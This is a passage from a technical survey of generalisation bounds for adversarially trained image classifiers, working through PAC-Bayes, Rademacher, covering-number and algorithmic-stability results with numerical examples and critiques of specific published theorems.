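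A developer who can certify training images can also certify held-out ones, which gives a much better guarantee. With 10,000 held-out test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the worst-case error on new data is at most the certified test error plus 1.5 percentage points. The generalisation bound is therefore more useful for studying how the gap depends on the weights than for guaranteeing a particular network's performance.

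### Whether the lemma covers Wasserstein attacks

Xiao and colleagues' theorem does not cover WRM, which has no fixed radius. The argument below applies their key lemma to WRM and is not a published result.

Let $\ell_\lambda(f_w)$ be the highest value of the WRM objective, $\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The penalty is the same for the trained network and its noisy copy, so it cancels when we compare them at the same $\delta$. The key lemma holds for maxima as well as minima. If the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in the scores,

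$$\big|\ell_\lambda(f_{w+u})-\ell_\lambda(f_w)\big|\le e(B+r)\,p_d\sum_{l=1}^d\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2},$$

where $r$ is the furthest that either attack moves the input. To find $r$, note that $\delta=0$ costs nothing, so the best perturbation must raise the loss by at least its own penalty. The loss rises by at most $p_d\|\delta\|_2$, which means that $\|\delta\|_2\le2p_d/\lambda$. The noisy copy's product of spectral norms is at most $e\,p_d$, so $r=2e\,p_d/\lambda$ covers both networks. This derivation requires neither $\kappa$ nor $\lambda>L$, and it holds for ReLU networks.

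It does not control the margin at the point that WRM finds, which is the subject of Farnia and colleagues' WRM theorem. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and the objective has two equally high peaks, one at the image itself, where the loss is 0.3, and one at distance 1, where the loss is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.5. With two classes and cross-entropy, the margin is 1.05 at the first peak and −0.20 at the second. A tiny change in the weights can decide which peak is higher, and so whether the image counts as an error, although $\ell_\lambda$ hardly changes. The condition $\lambda>L$ excludes this case because the objective then has only one peak, so the WRM margin theorem still needs that condition.

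Bounding $\ell_\lambda$ is enough to bound the worst-case error. If some perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ causes an error, the cross-entropy there is at least $\ln2$, or 0.49 after dividing by $\sqrt2$ to meet the Lipschitz condition. Hence $\ell_\lambda\ge0.49-\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$ for that input. The PAC-Bayes argument then bounds the share of new inputs with $\ell_\lambda$ above this threshold by the share of training images above a slightly lower one, plus the usual square-root term. For a smooth network with $\lambda>L$, gradient ascent finds $\ell_\lambda$ to any desired accuracy, so the training share is computable and WRM itself provides the certificate. The method works only for small radii, because the threshold must be positive. For the example network, $\lambda$ must exceed 5, so $\varepsilon$ must be less than about 0.44.

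## Rademacher and covering-number bounds

The PAC-Bayes proofs measure how much noise one trained network can tolerate. Rademacher bounds instead depend on how well the losses across a whole class of candidate networks can match random signs. For linear classifiers, these bounds need no condition on the gradient, because the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have either replaced the worst-case loss with a simpler one or found ways to work without a formula.

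### Rademacher complexity

Give each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$ of functions is

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big],$$

the average, over all choices of signs, of the best match that any function in the class achieves. Take four examples. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. If the class contains the constant functions $+1$ and $-1$, one of them always agrees with the majority of the signs, and the complexity is 0.375. A class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

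For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set, every function in the class has an average loss on new data of at most

$$\text{training loss}+2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

To account for attacks, let $\mathcal G$ contain the worst-case losses $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)$. The theorem still applies, since each of these is a fixed function of the example once the weights are fixed. Bounding the complexity of this class is the difficult part. The class must be restricted, because AlexNet can fit random labels even under attack, and a class that can do this has nearly the largest possible complexity.

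### Covering numbers

The covering number, which Sinha and colleagues also use, gives one way to bound the complexity. It is the number of functions $N(\zeta)$ needed to come within $\zeta$ of every function in the class. For example, if the class consists of the functions $x\mapsto wx$ with $|w|\le1$, for inputs between $-1$ and 1, then the ten functions with $w=-0.9,-0.7,\dots,0.9$ cover it at $\zeta=0.1$. With $D$ weights, the covering number can grow like a constant to the power $D$, so its logarithm can grow in proportion to $D$.

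If the functions take values between $-1$ and 1, then

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)\le\zeta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\zeta)}{n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the one-weight class gives $0.1+0.01$. A smaller $\zeta$ reduces the first term and barely increases the second. Dudley's integral refines this inequality by combining covers at many scales. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) also applies the method to classifiers that run on quantum computers.

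### Linear classifiers

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes this score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Some perturbation achieves this limit, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

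The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. The two-dimensional example from the first section has $w=(3,4)$ and a lead of 1. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, a Euclidean attack lowers the lead to $1-0.25\cdot5=-0.25$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers it to $1-0.25\cdot7=-0.75$.

The amount subtracted is the same for every image, and a small change in $w$ changes it only slightly. When $w$ is near zero, a small change can reverse the attack's direction but barely changes the worst-case lead, so a lower bound on the gradient is unnecessary.

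Suppose the attack is limited in the $\ell_p$ norm, the weights satisfy $\|w\|_q\le V$, and inputs have $k$ coordinates. Write $\bar\sigma$ for the mean of the random signs. The complexity of the worst-case leads is

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_q\le V}\Big[\Big\langle w,\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i\Big\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\bar\sigma\Big].$$

Without the last term, this is the attack-free complexity $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$. The attack contributes only through the single random number $\bar\sigma$, whose average size is at most $1/\sqrt n$, and it can increase the supremum only when $\bar\sigma$ is negative. The largest possible $\|w\|_*$ is $cV$, with $c=\max(1,k^{1-1/p-1/q})$. Together with a matching argument from below, this gives

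$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R(\mathcal F),\ \frac{\varepsilon cV}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big\}\le\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon cV}{2\sqrt n}.$$

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved upper and lower bounds of this form for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where $c=k^{1-1/q}$. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended them to every $\ell_p$ attack, with the constants above.

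The factor $c$ depends on the dimension $k$ when $1/p+1/q<1$. For weights of limited Euclidean length, an $\ell_\infty$ attack gives $c=\sqrt k$ and a Euclidean attack gives $c=1$. Limiting the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights instead gives $c=1$ for every attack, but this helps only if a few coordinates are enough for classification. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 55, so the bound still depends on the dimension through $V$.

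Even a factor of $\sqrt k$ adds little to the bound for images. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the upper bound adds $\varepsilon\sqrt k/2=0.87$ to a quantity that is roughly the length of a typical image, and a uniformly mid-grey image has length 27.7. A Euclidean attack at 5% of the input length adds 2.5% to the attack-free bound. Yin and colleagues take the fact that the attack never reduces the complexity as evidence that robust generalisation can be harder. This supports the direction of the effect, but an increase of a few per cent cannot account for gaps of tens of points.

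They also tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at three resolutions (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels). With each image's Euclidean length held fixed, the gap under attack grew with the number of pixels. However, they made the largest images by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$, and they kept $\varepsilon$ the same. If the four pixels have weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$, they add $\frac a2\sum w_j$ to the score, and the attack can remove $\varepsilon\sum|w_j|$. A single pixel with weight $w=\frac12\sum w_j$ adds the same amount, and $\varepsilon\sum|w_j|$ is at least $2\varepsilon|w|$. For a linear classifier, enlarging the images this way is therefore equivalent to doubling $\varepsilon$ at the original resolution.

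### What hidden layers change

Without attacks, proofs for deep networks usually proceed one layer at a time. Once the earlier layers are fixed, the next layer's inputs are a fixed set of $n$ vectors, and the proof only has to cover that layer's weights. Under attack, these vectors also depend on the later layers. For example, in the network $v\,\phi(x)$, with ReLU activation $\phi$ and a positive label, the attacker lowers $x$ if $v=1$ and raises it if $v=-1$, so the hidden unit's input depends on the output weight $v$.

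An attack can also reduce complexity when the model has hidden layers. Awasthi and colleagues show this for a single ReLU unit. If an image with a positive label has norm at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker can move it to zero, where the unit outputs zero for every choice of weights. The image therefore cannot help the class match random signs.

For deep ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $P$, Yin and colleagues prove that an $\ell_\infty$ attack makes the complexity at least a constant times

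$$\frac{P\,(\bar b+\varepsilon\sqrt k)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar b$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. They contrast the explicit $\sqrt k$ with attack-free bounds, which depend on dimension only logarithmically. But $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ is simply the Euclidean length of the largest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Moreover, a lower bound on Rademacher complexity concerns the worst network in the class, and a trained network can generalise much better.

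### Replacing the worst-case loss

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for every path through the network. This "tree transform" moves the maximisation into the first layer, where the linear formula applies. A network with two hidden layers of two units has four paths, and one with four hidden layers of 100 units has 100 million. The transformed loss is at least the worst-case loss, and for a network of $d$ layers the complexity of the transformed class is at most

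$$\Big(\prod_{j=2}^d a_j\Big)\big(\|W_1\|_FB+a_*\varepsilon\big)\,\frac{\sqrt{2(d-1)\ln2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of layer $j$, and $a_*$ is the largest dual norm of a row in the first layer. For a Euclidean attack, the term with $\varepsilon$ increases the bound by at most the ratio $\varepsilon/B$.

The weakness is in the training term, because the transformed training loss can be large even when the real one is not. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\phi(x)$, with output weights $+1$ and $-1$. The network's output is zero everywhere, so no attack changes it. At $x=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, however, the tree transform lowers one unit's input to 0.5 and raises the other's to 1.5, which gives an output of $-1$.

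For ReLU networks with one hidden layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Yin and colleagues use a different substitute, based on a semidefinite program. This is a convex optimisation problem over matrices, solvable in polynomial time, and its value bounds how much an attack can reduce the margin. The resulting complexity term depends only logarithmically on dimension if the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded.

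Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that bounds for substitute losses cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. They are right, because the substitute's gap can differ from the real one. But both of these substitutes are upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss on new data is still at most the substitute's training loss plus the complexity term.

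A one-step attack can underestimate the worst-case loss, so a bound on the one-step loss does not bound the worst-case loss. Gao and Wang (2021) bounded the FGSM loss for deep networks. In their PAC-Bayes paper, Xiao and colleagues describe Gao and Wang's assumptions as similar to those of Farnia and colleagues, and their bound as similar to the FGM theorem. That theorem requires the gradient to have length at least $\kappa>0$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of any possible input, for every label and every network in the class. Where gradients are short, the attack can move the same image to distant points for two nearby networks, which is an obstacle both for a covering argument for the one-step loss and for the PAC-Bayes proof.

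*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) also bounds a class defined without a maximum. It covers ADMM-DAD, a network whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm, and computes the covering numbers from Lipschitz constants.

### Two-layer networks without a substitute

Awasthi and colleagues bound the worst-case loss itself for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. The activation only has to be Lipschitz and map zero to zero. Compared with the linear case, their bound has an additional factor of

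$$1+\sqrt{k(m+1)\ln36}.$$

For CIFAR-10 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 1,055, and offsetting it would take 1.1 million times as many images. The factor is roughly the square root of the number of hidden-layer weights, $km$. Awasthi and colleagues themselves call this dependence problematic.

For ReLU networks, a second bound is meant to avoid the factor above by describing the worst perturbation more closely. If an image has norm at least $\varepsilon$, some worst perturbation has norm exactly $\varepsilon$. For $\ell_p$ attacks with $1<p<\infty$, the perturbation is also determined by which hidden units receive a positive, zero or negative input at the attacked point. The training images can then be grouped by their pattern of signs, and the bound replaces the factor with the number of possible groupings times the square root of the largest number of groups. Under further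 assumptions, the number of groups is at most $m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This limit grows very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and it does not control the number of possible groupings, which also multiplies the bound.

### Covering the worst-case losses of deep networks

Xiao, Fan and colleagues gave what they describe as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. They compare two networks at points they call intermediate adversarial examples, so they don't need a formula for the optimal attack. They then build a cover layer by layer, using an induction that allows the inputs to depend on the network. By the key lemma from the previous section, a cover that is accurate at every point in the ball also covers the worst-case losses.

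Let the Frobenius norm of layer $i$ be at most $M_i$, and let $h$ be the largest width, including the number of input coordinates. Their bound is

$$\mathfrak R\le\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{d\log d}\,\prod_{i=1}^dM_i}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The activation must be Lipschitz and map zero to zero, so ReLU qualifies. There is no condition on the size or smoothness of the gradient.

An older attack-free bound, which Xiao, Fan and colleagues use for comparison, has $2^d$ in place of $h\sqrt{d\log d}$. For the example network (five layers of width 100, each with a squared Frobenius norm of 10), the attack-free bound is about 2,200 and the adversarial bound about 20,600, ignoring constants. Counting the 3,072 input coordinates in $h$ raises the adversarial bound to about 630,000. At width 100, the adversarial bound is smaller from nine layers on, because $2^d$ grows faster than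 $\sqrt{d\log d}$. However, the attack-free version of Khim and Loh's bound grows only like $\sqrt d$.

The extra width factor, like that of Awasthi and colleagues, reflects the number of weights. A network with $d$ layers of width $h$ has $dh^2$ weights, and the square root of that is $h\sqrt d$. The factor does not come from the attack, since it remains when $\varepsilon=0$, and the PAC-Bayes theorem without $\kappa$ has only $\sqrt{h\ln(dh)}$ in its place. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) again takes the covering number of the worst-case class as its main problem.

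Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) computed a covering number for adversarial losses by another method. Xiao and colleagues report that both this bound and the one by Xiao, Fan and colleagues remain notably larger than attack-free bounds. Instead of covering the weights, one can replace the ball around each image with a finite grid of perturbations. This requires an upper limit, but no lower limit, on how fast the loss changes with the input, and the weight norms supply that upper limit. Some attack-free covers depend on the number of inputs only through its logarithm, so they can tolerate very many grid points, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. With a spacing of $\varepsilon/10$ in 3,072 dimensions, the logarithm rises from 11 for the training images alone to about 9,400, which multiplies the bound by about 29.

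More and colleagues avoid both kinds of grid by choosing a class that the attack cannot enlarge. They use the squared loss and take all functions with values between $-1$ and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most $C$. Let $f^+(x)$ and $f^-(x)$ be the highest and lowest values of $f$ in a Euclidean ball around $x$. The ball moves with $x$, so $f^+$ and $f^-$ also have Lipschitz constant at most $C$ and belong to the class. The worst-case squared loss is the larger of their two squared losses, and its complexity is at most twice that of the squared loss without an attack.

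This argument fails for networks of a fixed size, because the maximum of a network over a ball is generally not another network of that size. The class of all Lipschitz functions is also large. The logarithm of its covering number is of order $((1+C\Delta)/\zeta)^k$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the input space, so the complexity bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/k}$.

### What κ costs when the proof counts weights

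For attack-specific losses, counting weights has the advantage that the bound on the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically with the loss's sensitivity to the weights. The following calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates this for a margin loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the lead grows from 0 to $\gamma$, and so stays between 0 and 1. At most $(1+2/\rho)^D$ networks are needed to cover $D$ weights with relative accuracy $\rho$ in each layer. If the attack makes the loss a million times more sensitive to the weights, $\rho$ must be a million times smaller, but this adds only about 14 per weight to the logarithm. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the same increase in sensitivity multiplies the square-root term by a million.

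The example network has 50,000 weights, as many as there are training images. The table gives the complexity bound at $\zeta=0.1$ for networks with spectral norms of at most 1, using the sensitivities from the earlier proofs. The PGM row uses 15 steps and the corrected recursion.

| Attack | $\kappa$ | PAC-Bayes square-root term | Complexity bound from counting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | – | 202 | 4.5 |
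| FGM | 1 | 2,700 | 5.3 |
| FGM | 0.01 | 250,000 | 6.1 |
| PGM | 1 | $2.7\times10^{11}$ | 8.1 |

The bounds in the last column are still useless at this sample size because they exceed 1, and a loss between 0 and 1 can't have a complexity above 1. They would become informative only with several dozen times as many images as weights. They also still require the assumption about $\kappa$, because the logarithm is infinite at $\kappa=0$. But the enormous factors in the FGM and PGM theorems come from combining that assumption with a norm-based proof.

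### Comparison of the bounds

The table leaves out the product of layer norms, which appears in all the network bounds and can grow exponentially with depth.

| Work | Loss bounded | Class | Gradient or smoothness condition | Dependence on dimension and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Worst-case, $\ell_\infty$ | Linear | None | $k^{1-1/q}$ in the attack term |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Worst-case, any $\ell_p$ | Linear | None | $\max(1,k^{1-1/p-1/q})$ in the attack term |
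| Khim and Loh | Tree transform, at least the worst-case loss | Networks of any depth | None | No explicit dimension; $\sqrt d$ |
| Yin and colleagues | Semidefinite substitute, at least the worst-case loss | ReLU, one hidden layer | None | Logarithmic in dimension if the first layer's $\ell_1$ norm is bounded |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Worst-case, any $\ell_p$ | One hidden layer of $m$ units | None | $\sqrt{km}$, besides the linear factor |
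| Gao and Wang | One-step attack | Deep networks | Similar to the FGM theorem's | Similar to the FGM theorem's |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues | Worst-case, any $\ell_p$ | Deep networks | None | $h\sqrt{d\log d}$, with $h\ge k$ |
| More and colleagues | Worst-case squared loss, Euclidean | All bounded Lipschitz functions | Upper limit on the function's rate of change | Rate $n^{-1/k}$; depth plays no role |

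## Stability bounds: how far the attack separates two models

Unlike the PAC-Bayes and Rademacher bounds, which hold for every network in a class, stability bounds cover only the network that a particular training algorithm produces. They bound the generalisation gap by how much that network changes when one training example is replaced. In adversarial training, the size of that change depends on how strongly the attack amplifies a small difference between two networks' weights.

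### Uniform stability

Let $S$ and $S'$ be two training sets of size $n$ that differ in one example, and let $h(w,z)$ be the loss of a network with weights $w$ on a labelled example $z$. In adversarial training, $h$ is the loss under attack. A training algorithm $\mathcal A$ is $\rho$-uniformly stable if, for all such $S$, $S'$ and $z$,

$$\mathbb E\big[h(\mathcal A(S),z)-h(\mathcal A(S'),z)\big]\le\rho,$$

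where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\rho$. If we replace a training example $z_i$ with a new example $z'$ from the same source, the network trained on the original set has, on average, the same loss on $z'$ as the network trained on the altered set has on $z_i$. The expected gap is therefore the average difference in loss on $z_i$ between a network trained without that example and one trained with it.

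This guarantee applies to the loss rather than the error rate, averaged over training sets. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes uniform stability as the most restrictive of several notions of stability, because it must hold for the worst training set, replacement and test example. Other notions average over some of these.

### The basic step for a smooth loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws one example per step and moves the weights by $-\nu\nabla_wh$, where $\nu$ is the step size. Suppose that $h$ is convex in the weights and that its weight gradient has length at most $\Lambda_w$ and Lipschitz constant $H_w$. SGD runs on $S$ and $S'$ from the same starting point with the same random draws, and $D_t$ now denotes the distance between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps.

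With probability $1-1/n$, both runs draw the same example. For a smooth convex loss, the gradients $g$ and $g'$ at two points $w$ and $w'$ satisfy $\langle g-g',w-w'\rangle\ge\|g-g'\|^2/H_w$, so

$$\|(w-\nu g)-(w'-\nu g')\|^2\le\|w-w'\|^2-\nu\Big(\frac2{H_w}-\nu\Big)\|g-g'\|^2 .$$

If $\nu\le2/H_w$, the step cannot increase the distance. With probability $1/n$, the runs draw the two examples that differ, and the distance grows by at most $2\nu\Lambda_w$. After $T$ steps,

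$$\mathbb E[D_T]\le\frac{2\Lambda_w\nu T}{n},\qquad \text{expected gap}\le\frac{2\Lambda_w^2\nu T}{n}.$$

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this result, which goes back to Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016). $T/n$ is the number of passes through the data, so more examples reduce the bound only if the number of steps or their size does not grow in proportion.

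The constants are large for deep networks. As long as the example network's spectral norms stay at 1, $\Lambda_w$ is at most about 109, and a single pass with $\nu=0.01$ would give a bound of about 240 even if the network's loss were convex.

### Why the maximum makes the loss non-smooth

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of the ordinary loss evaluated at the worst perturbation. If a small change in the weights moves the worst perturbation to a distant point, the gradient jumps.

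Linear regression shows this in one dimension. Let the loss be $(wx-1)^2$ at $x=1$, and let the attacker move $x$ by up to 0.5. The worst-case loss is

$$\big(|w-1|+0.5|w|\big)^2 .$$

The attacker chooses $x=0.5$ when $w$ is small and positive, which gives the loss a slope of about −1, and $x=1.5$ when $w$ is small and negative, which gives a slope of about −3. Two models at $w=0.001$ and $w=-0.001$ are 0.002 apart, but one gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example leaves them about 0.2 apart. Without an attack, the loss is smooth everywhere.

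*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) uses linear regression to identify where such kinks occur. Under a Euclidean attack, they occur when all the weights are zero or when the model fits an example exactly. An $\ell_\infty$ attack adds kinks wherever a single weight is zero, so the non-smooth region is much larger.

The size of a jump is limited, though. If the weight gradient changes by at most $H_x$ per unit of movement in the input, then

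$$\|\nabla_wh(w)-\nabla_wh(w')\|\le H_w\|w-w'\|+2\varepsilon H_x,$$

because two perturbations in the same ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, call this property approximate smoothness. In the regression example, $H_x=2$ at $w=0$, and the limit on the jump is exactly the observed 2.

The extra term disappears if the loss is strongly concave in the input, because the worst perturbation then moves smoothly with the weights. WRM achieves the same effect by adding a penalty with $\lambda>L$. Without such a condition, the proof can use only the fixed limit of $2\varepsilon$, which is why Farnia and colleagues introduced $\kappa$.

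### Two bounds for convex losses

Xing and colleagues apply an existing analysis of non-smooth convex losses. For such a loss, $\langle g-g',w-w'\rangle$ is still non-negative, so a step on the same example adds at most $4\nu^2\Lambda_w^2$ to the squared distance. Over $T$ steps this gives a distance of order $\nu\Lambda_w\sqrt T$, and the replaced example contributes as before:

$$\mathbb E[D_T]=\mathcal O\Big(\Lambda_w\nu\sqrt T+\frac{\Lambda_w\nu T}{n}\Big).$$

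Both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ if $T=n^2$ and $\nu=n^{-3/2}$. For CIFAR-10 that means 2.5 billion steps of size $9\times10^{-8}$, a schedule Xing and colleagues call impractical. They propose adding Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs during training to keep the runs away from the kinks. In a simulated regression with 1,000 examples, noise lowered the 99.9th percentile of the gradient's estimated rate of change from 323 to below 250.

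Their bound is the same for every attack radius, even as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Xiao and colleagues use approximate smoothness to include the radius. A step of size at most $1/H_w$ on the same example now increases the distance by at most $2\varepsilon H_x\nu$, so

$$\text{expected gap}\le\Lambda_w\Big(2\varepsilon H_x+\frac{2\Lambda_w}{n}\Big)\nu T .$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the bound for ordinary training. The first term does not contain $n$, so more data does not reduce it at a fixed $\nu T$. The bound for non-convex losses with decreasing step sizes also has a term independent of $n$. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound for decentralised training with convex losses that likewise grows with the attack strength and the number of steps.

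This term does not show that the gap itself persists. After $T$ steps, the weights lie in a ball of radius $\nu T\Lambda_w$ around their starting point. For a fixed $\nu T$, covering-number bounds over that ball shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the worst perturbation. The lower bounds in both papers concern the distance between weights for specially constructed losses, and two distant weight vectors can have similar losses.

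The two upper bounds can be combined by taking the smaller one. Ignoring constants, the bound with $\varepsilon$ is smaller only while

$$\sqrt T<\frac{\Lambda_w}{\varepsilon H_x}.$$

With $\Lambda_w=H_x=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, this holds for about 1,100 steps, whereas 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take 78,000. The combined bound grows linearly at first and then like $\sqrt T$, switching sooner for larger $\varepsilon$. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, robust test accuracy similarly fell roughly linearly with $T$ for small $\varepsilon$ and more like $\sqrt T$ for large $\varepsilon$, a pattern they left unexplained. The similarity is only suggestive, because their networks were not convex.

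### The connection with robust overfitting

To explain robust overfitting, Xiao and colleagues add a standard limit on the optimisation error. With $R$ for the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the total is

$$\Big(2\varepsilon H_x\Lambda_w+\frac{2\Lambda_w^2}{n}\Big)\nu T+\frac{R^2}{\nu T}+\Lambda_w^2\nu .$$

More steps reduce the second term but increase the first, so the bound has a best stopping time:

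$$T^*=\frac{R}{\nu\sqrt{2\varepsilon H_x\Lambda_w+2\Lambda_w^2/n}} .$$

If $R=\Lambda_w=H_x=1$, $\nu=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$, then $T^*$ is about 15,800 without an attack and about 410 at $\varepsilon=0.03$. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the gap term, which is consistent with the use of weight averaging to reduce robust overfitting.

Experiments with a fixed learning rate support part of this account. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy declined faster at larger attack radii. But the theory does not match the timing of overfitting under the usual learning-rate schedule. Overfitting starts around the 100th epoch, when the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound on the generalisation gap grows ten times more slowly after that drop, because its growth rate is proportional to the learning rate.

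### The attack as a perturbation map

Every attack confined to the ball has the same approximate-smoothness constant, so the bound of Xiao and colleagues cannot distinguish a stable attack from an erratic one. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, address this by treating an attack as a function $J(x;y,w)$ that returns the perturbed input. They measure its sensitivity to the weights by its $c$-expansiveness,

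$$q_c(J)=\sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|w-w'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;y,w)-J(x;y,w')\|}{\|w-w'\|} .$$

At $c=0$ this is a Lipschitz constant. A positive $c$ leaves out pairs of networks that are closer than $c$.

Tian and Mao allow training to use one attack, $\pi$, and evaluation another, $J$. Their assumptions are on the standard loss, not directly on the attacked loss. The standard loss must change by at most $\Lambda_w$ per unit of movement in the weights and $\Lambda_x$ per unit in the input. Its gradient with respect to the weights must change by at most $H_w$ per unit in the weights and $H_x$ per unit in the input.

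When both runs draw the same example, the weight gradients differ for two reasons. The weights differ, which contributes at most $H_wD_t$, and so do the attacked inputs, which contribute at most $H_xq_c(\pi)D_t$. Hence

$$\mathbb E[D_{t+1}]\le\big(1+\nu H_w+\nu H_xq_c(\pi)\big)\mathbb E[D_t]+\frac{2\nu\Lambda_w}{n} .$$

For step sizes up to $1/H_w$, the main theorem states that there is a $c>0$ such that, for every $c^*\ge0$,

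$$\text{expected gap}\le\big(\Lambda_w+\Lambda_xq_{c^*}(J)\big)\frac{2\Lambda_w}{nH_w}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{H_x}{H_w}q_c(\pi)\Big)^t+2\varepsilon\sqrt k\,\Lambda_xQ(c^*) .$$

Here $k$ is the number of input coordinates, and $Q(c^*)$ is the probability that the two trained weight vectors are less than $c^*$ apart. The factor $2\varepsilon\sqrt k$ is the Euclidean diameter of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. If $J$ has a finite Lipschitz constant, setting $c^*=0$ removes the last term.

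Because its base is at least 2, the sum exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 steps. Keeping $\nu$ in the recursion gives a better bound, which grows on the order of $e^{a\nu T}$ for $a=H_w+H_xq_c(\pi)$. If $\nu T$ and $a$ stay fixed, this bound shrinks like $1/n$, unlike that of Xiao and colleagues. For convex losses, the 2 in the base becomes 1. For strongly convex losses and a sufficiently stable attack, the bound stops growing with $T$.

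$q_0$ is infinite for sign-based PGM, the version most developers use, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip the sign of a gradient entry. For $c>0$, $q_c$ is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt k/c$, which grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. In the proof, $c$ is the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs, which can depend on $n$, so the $1/n$ rate is not guaranteed when training uses the sign attack.

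For evaluation under the sign attack, Tian and Mao obtain a bound that converges to a constant of at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt k\,\Lambda_x$, which is $3.5\Lambda_x$ on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. They caution that the gap may still vanish, and a small change to their proof shows that it does for a fixed number of steps $T$. $Q(c^*)$ includes runs in which the two networks are identical, but these runs contribute nothing because identical networks receive identical attacks. If each step uses one example, the networks differ with probability at most $T/n$, so the last term is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt k\,\Lambda_xT/n$. This improves on the constant only during the first pass through the data, while $T<n$.

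### Expansiveness and the factor 2ε/κ

Expansiveness and the factor $2\varepsilon/\kappa$ both measure how strongly an attack amplifies a change in the weights. The constant $H_x$ also limits how fast the input gradient changes with the weights, because both rates come from the same mixed second derivatives. For Euclidean FGM, the normalisation lemma therefore gives

$$q_0\le\frac{2\varepsilon H_x}{\kappa} .$$

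Expansiveness thus combines two steps of the proof by Farnia and colleagues: how the weights affect the gradient, and how the gradient affects the attack.

The parameter $c$ gives a bound even when gradients are small, since Euclidean FGM has $q_c\le2\varepsilon/c$ even at $\kappa=0$. This does not help the PAC-Bayes proof, which needs stability under very small noise.

For several steps, let $\psi$ be the Lipschitz constant of the function that turns a gradient into an attack direction. With $r$ steps of size $\alpha$, Tian and Mao prove a bound that sums to

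$$q_0\le\frac{H_x}{L}\big((1+\alpha\psi L)^r-1\big),$$

where $L$ is again the limit on how fast the input gradient changes with the input. Setting $\psi=2/\kappa$ reproduces the corrected PGM recursion, not the smaller published factor.

### Experiments with smoother attacks

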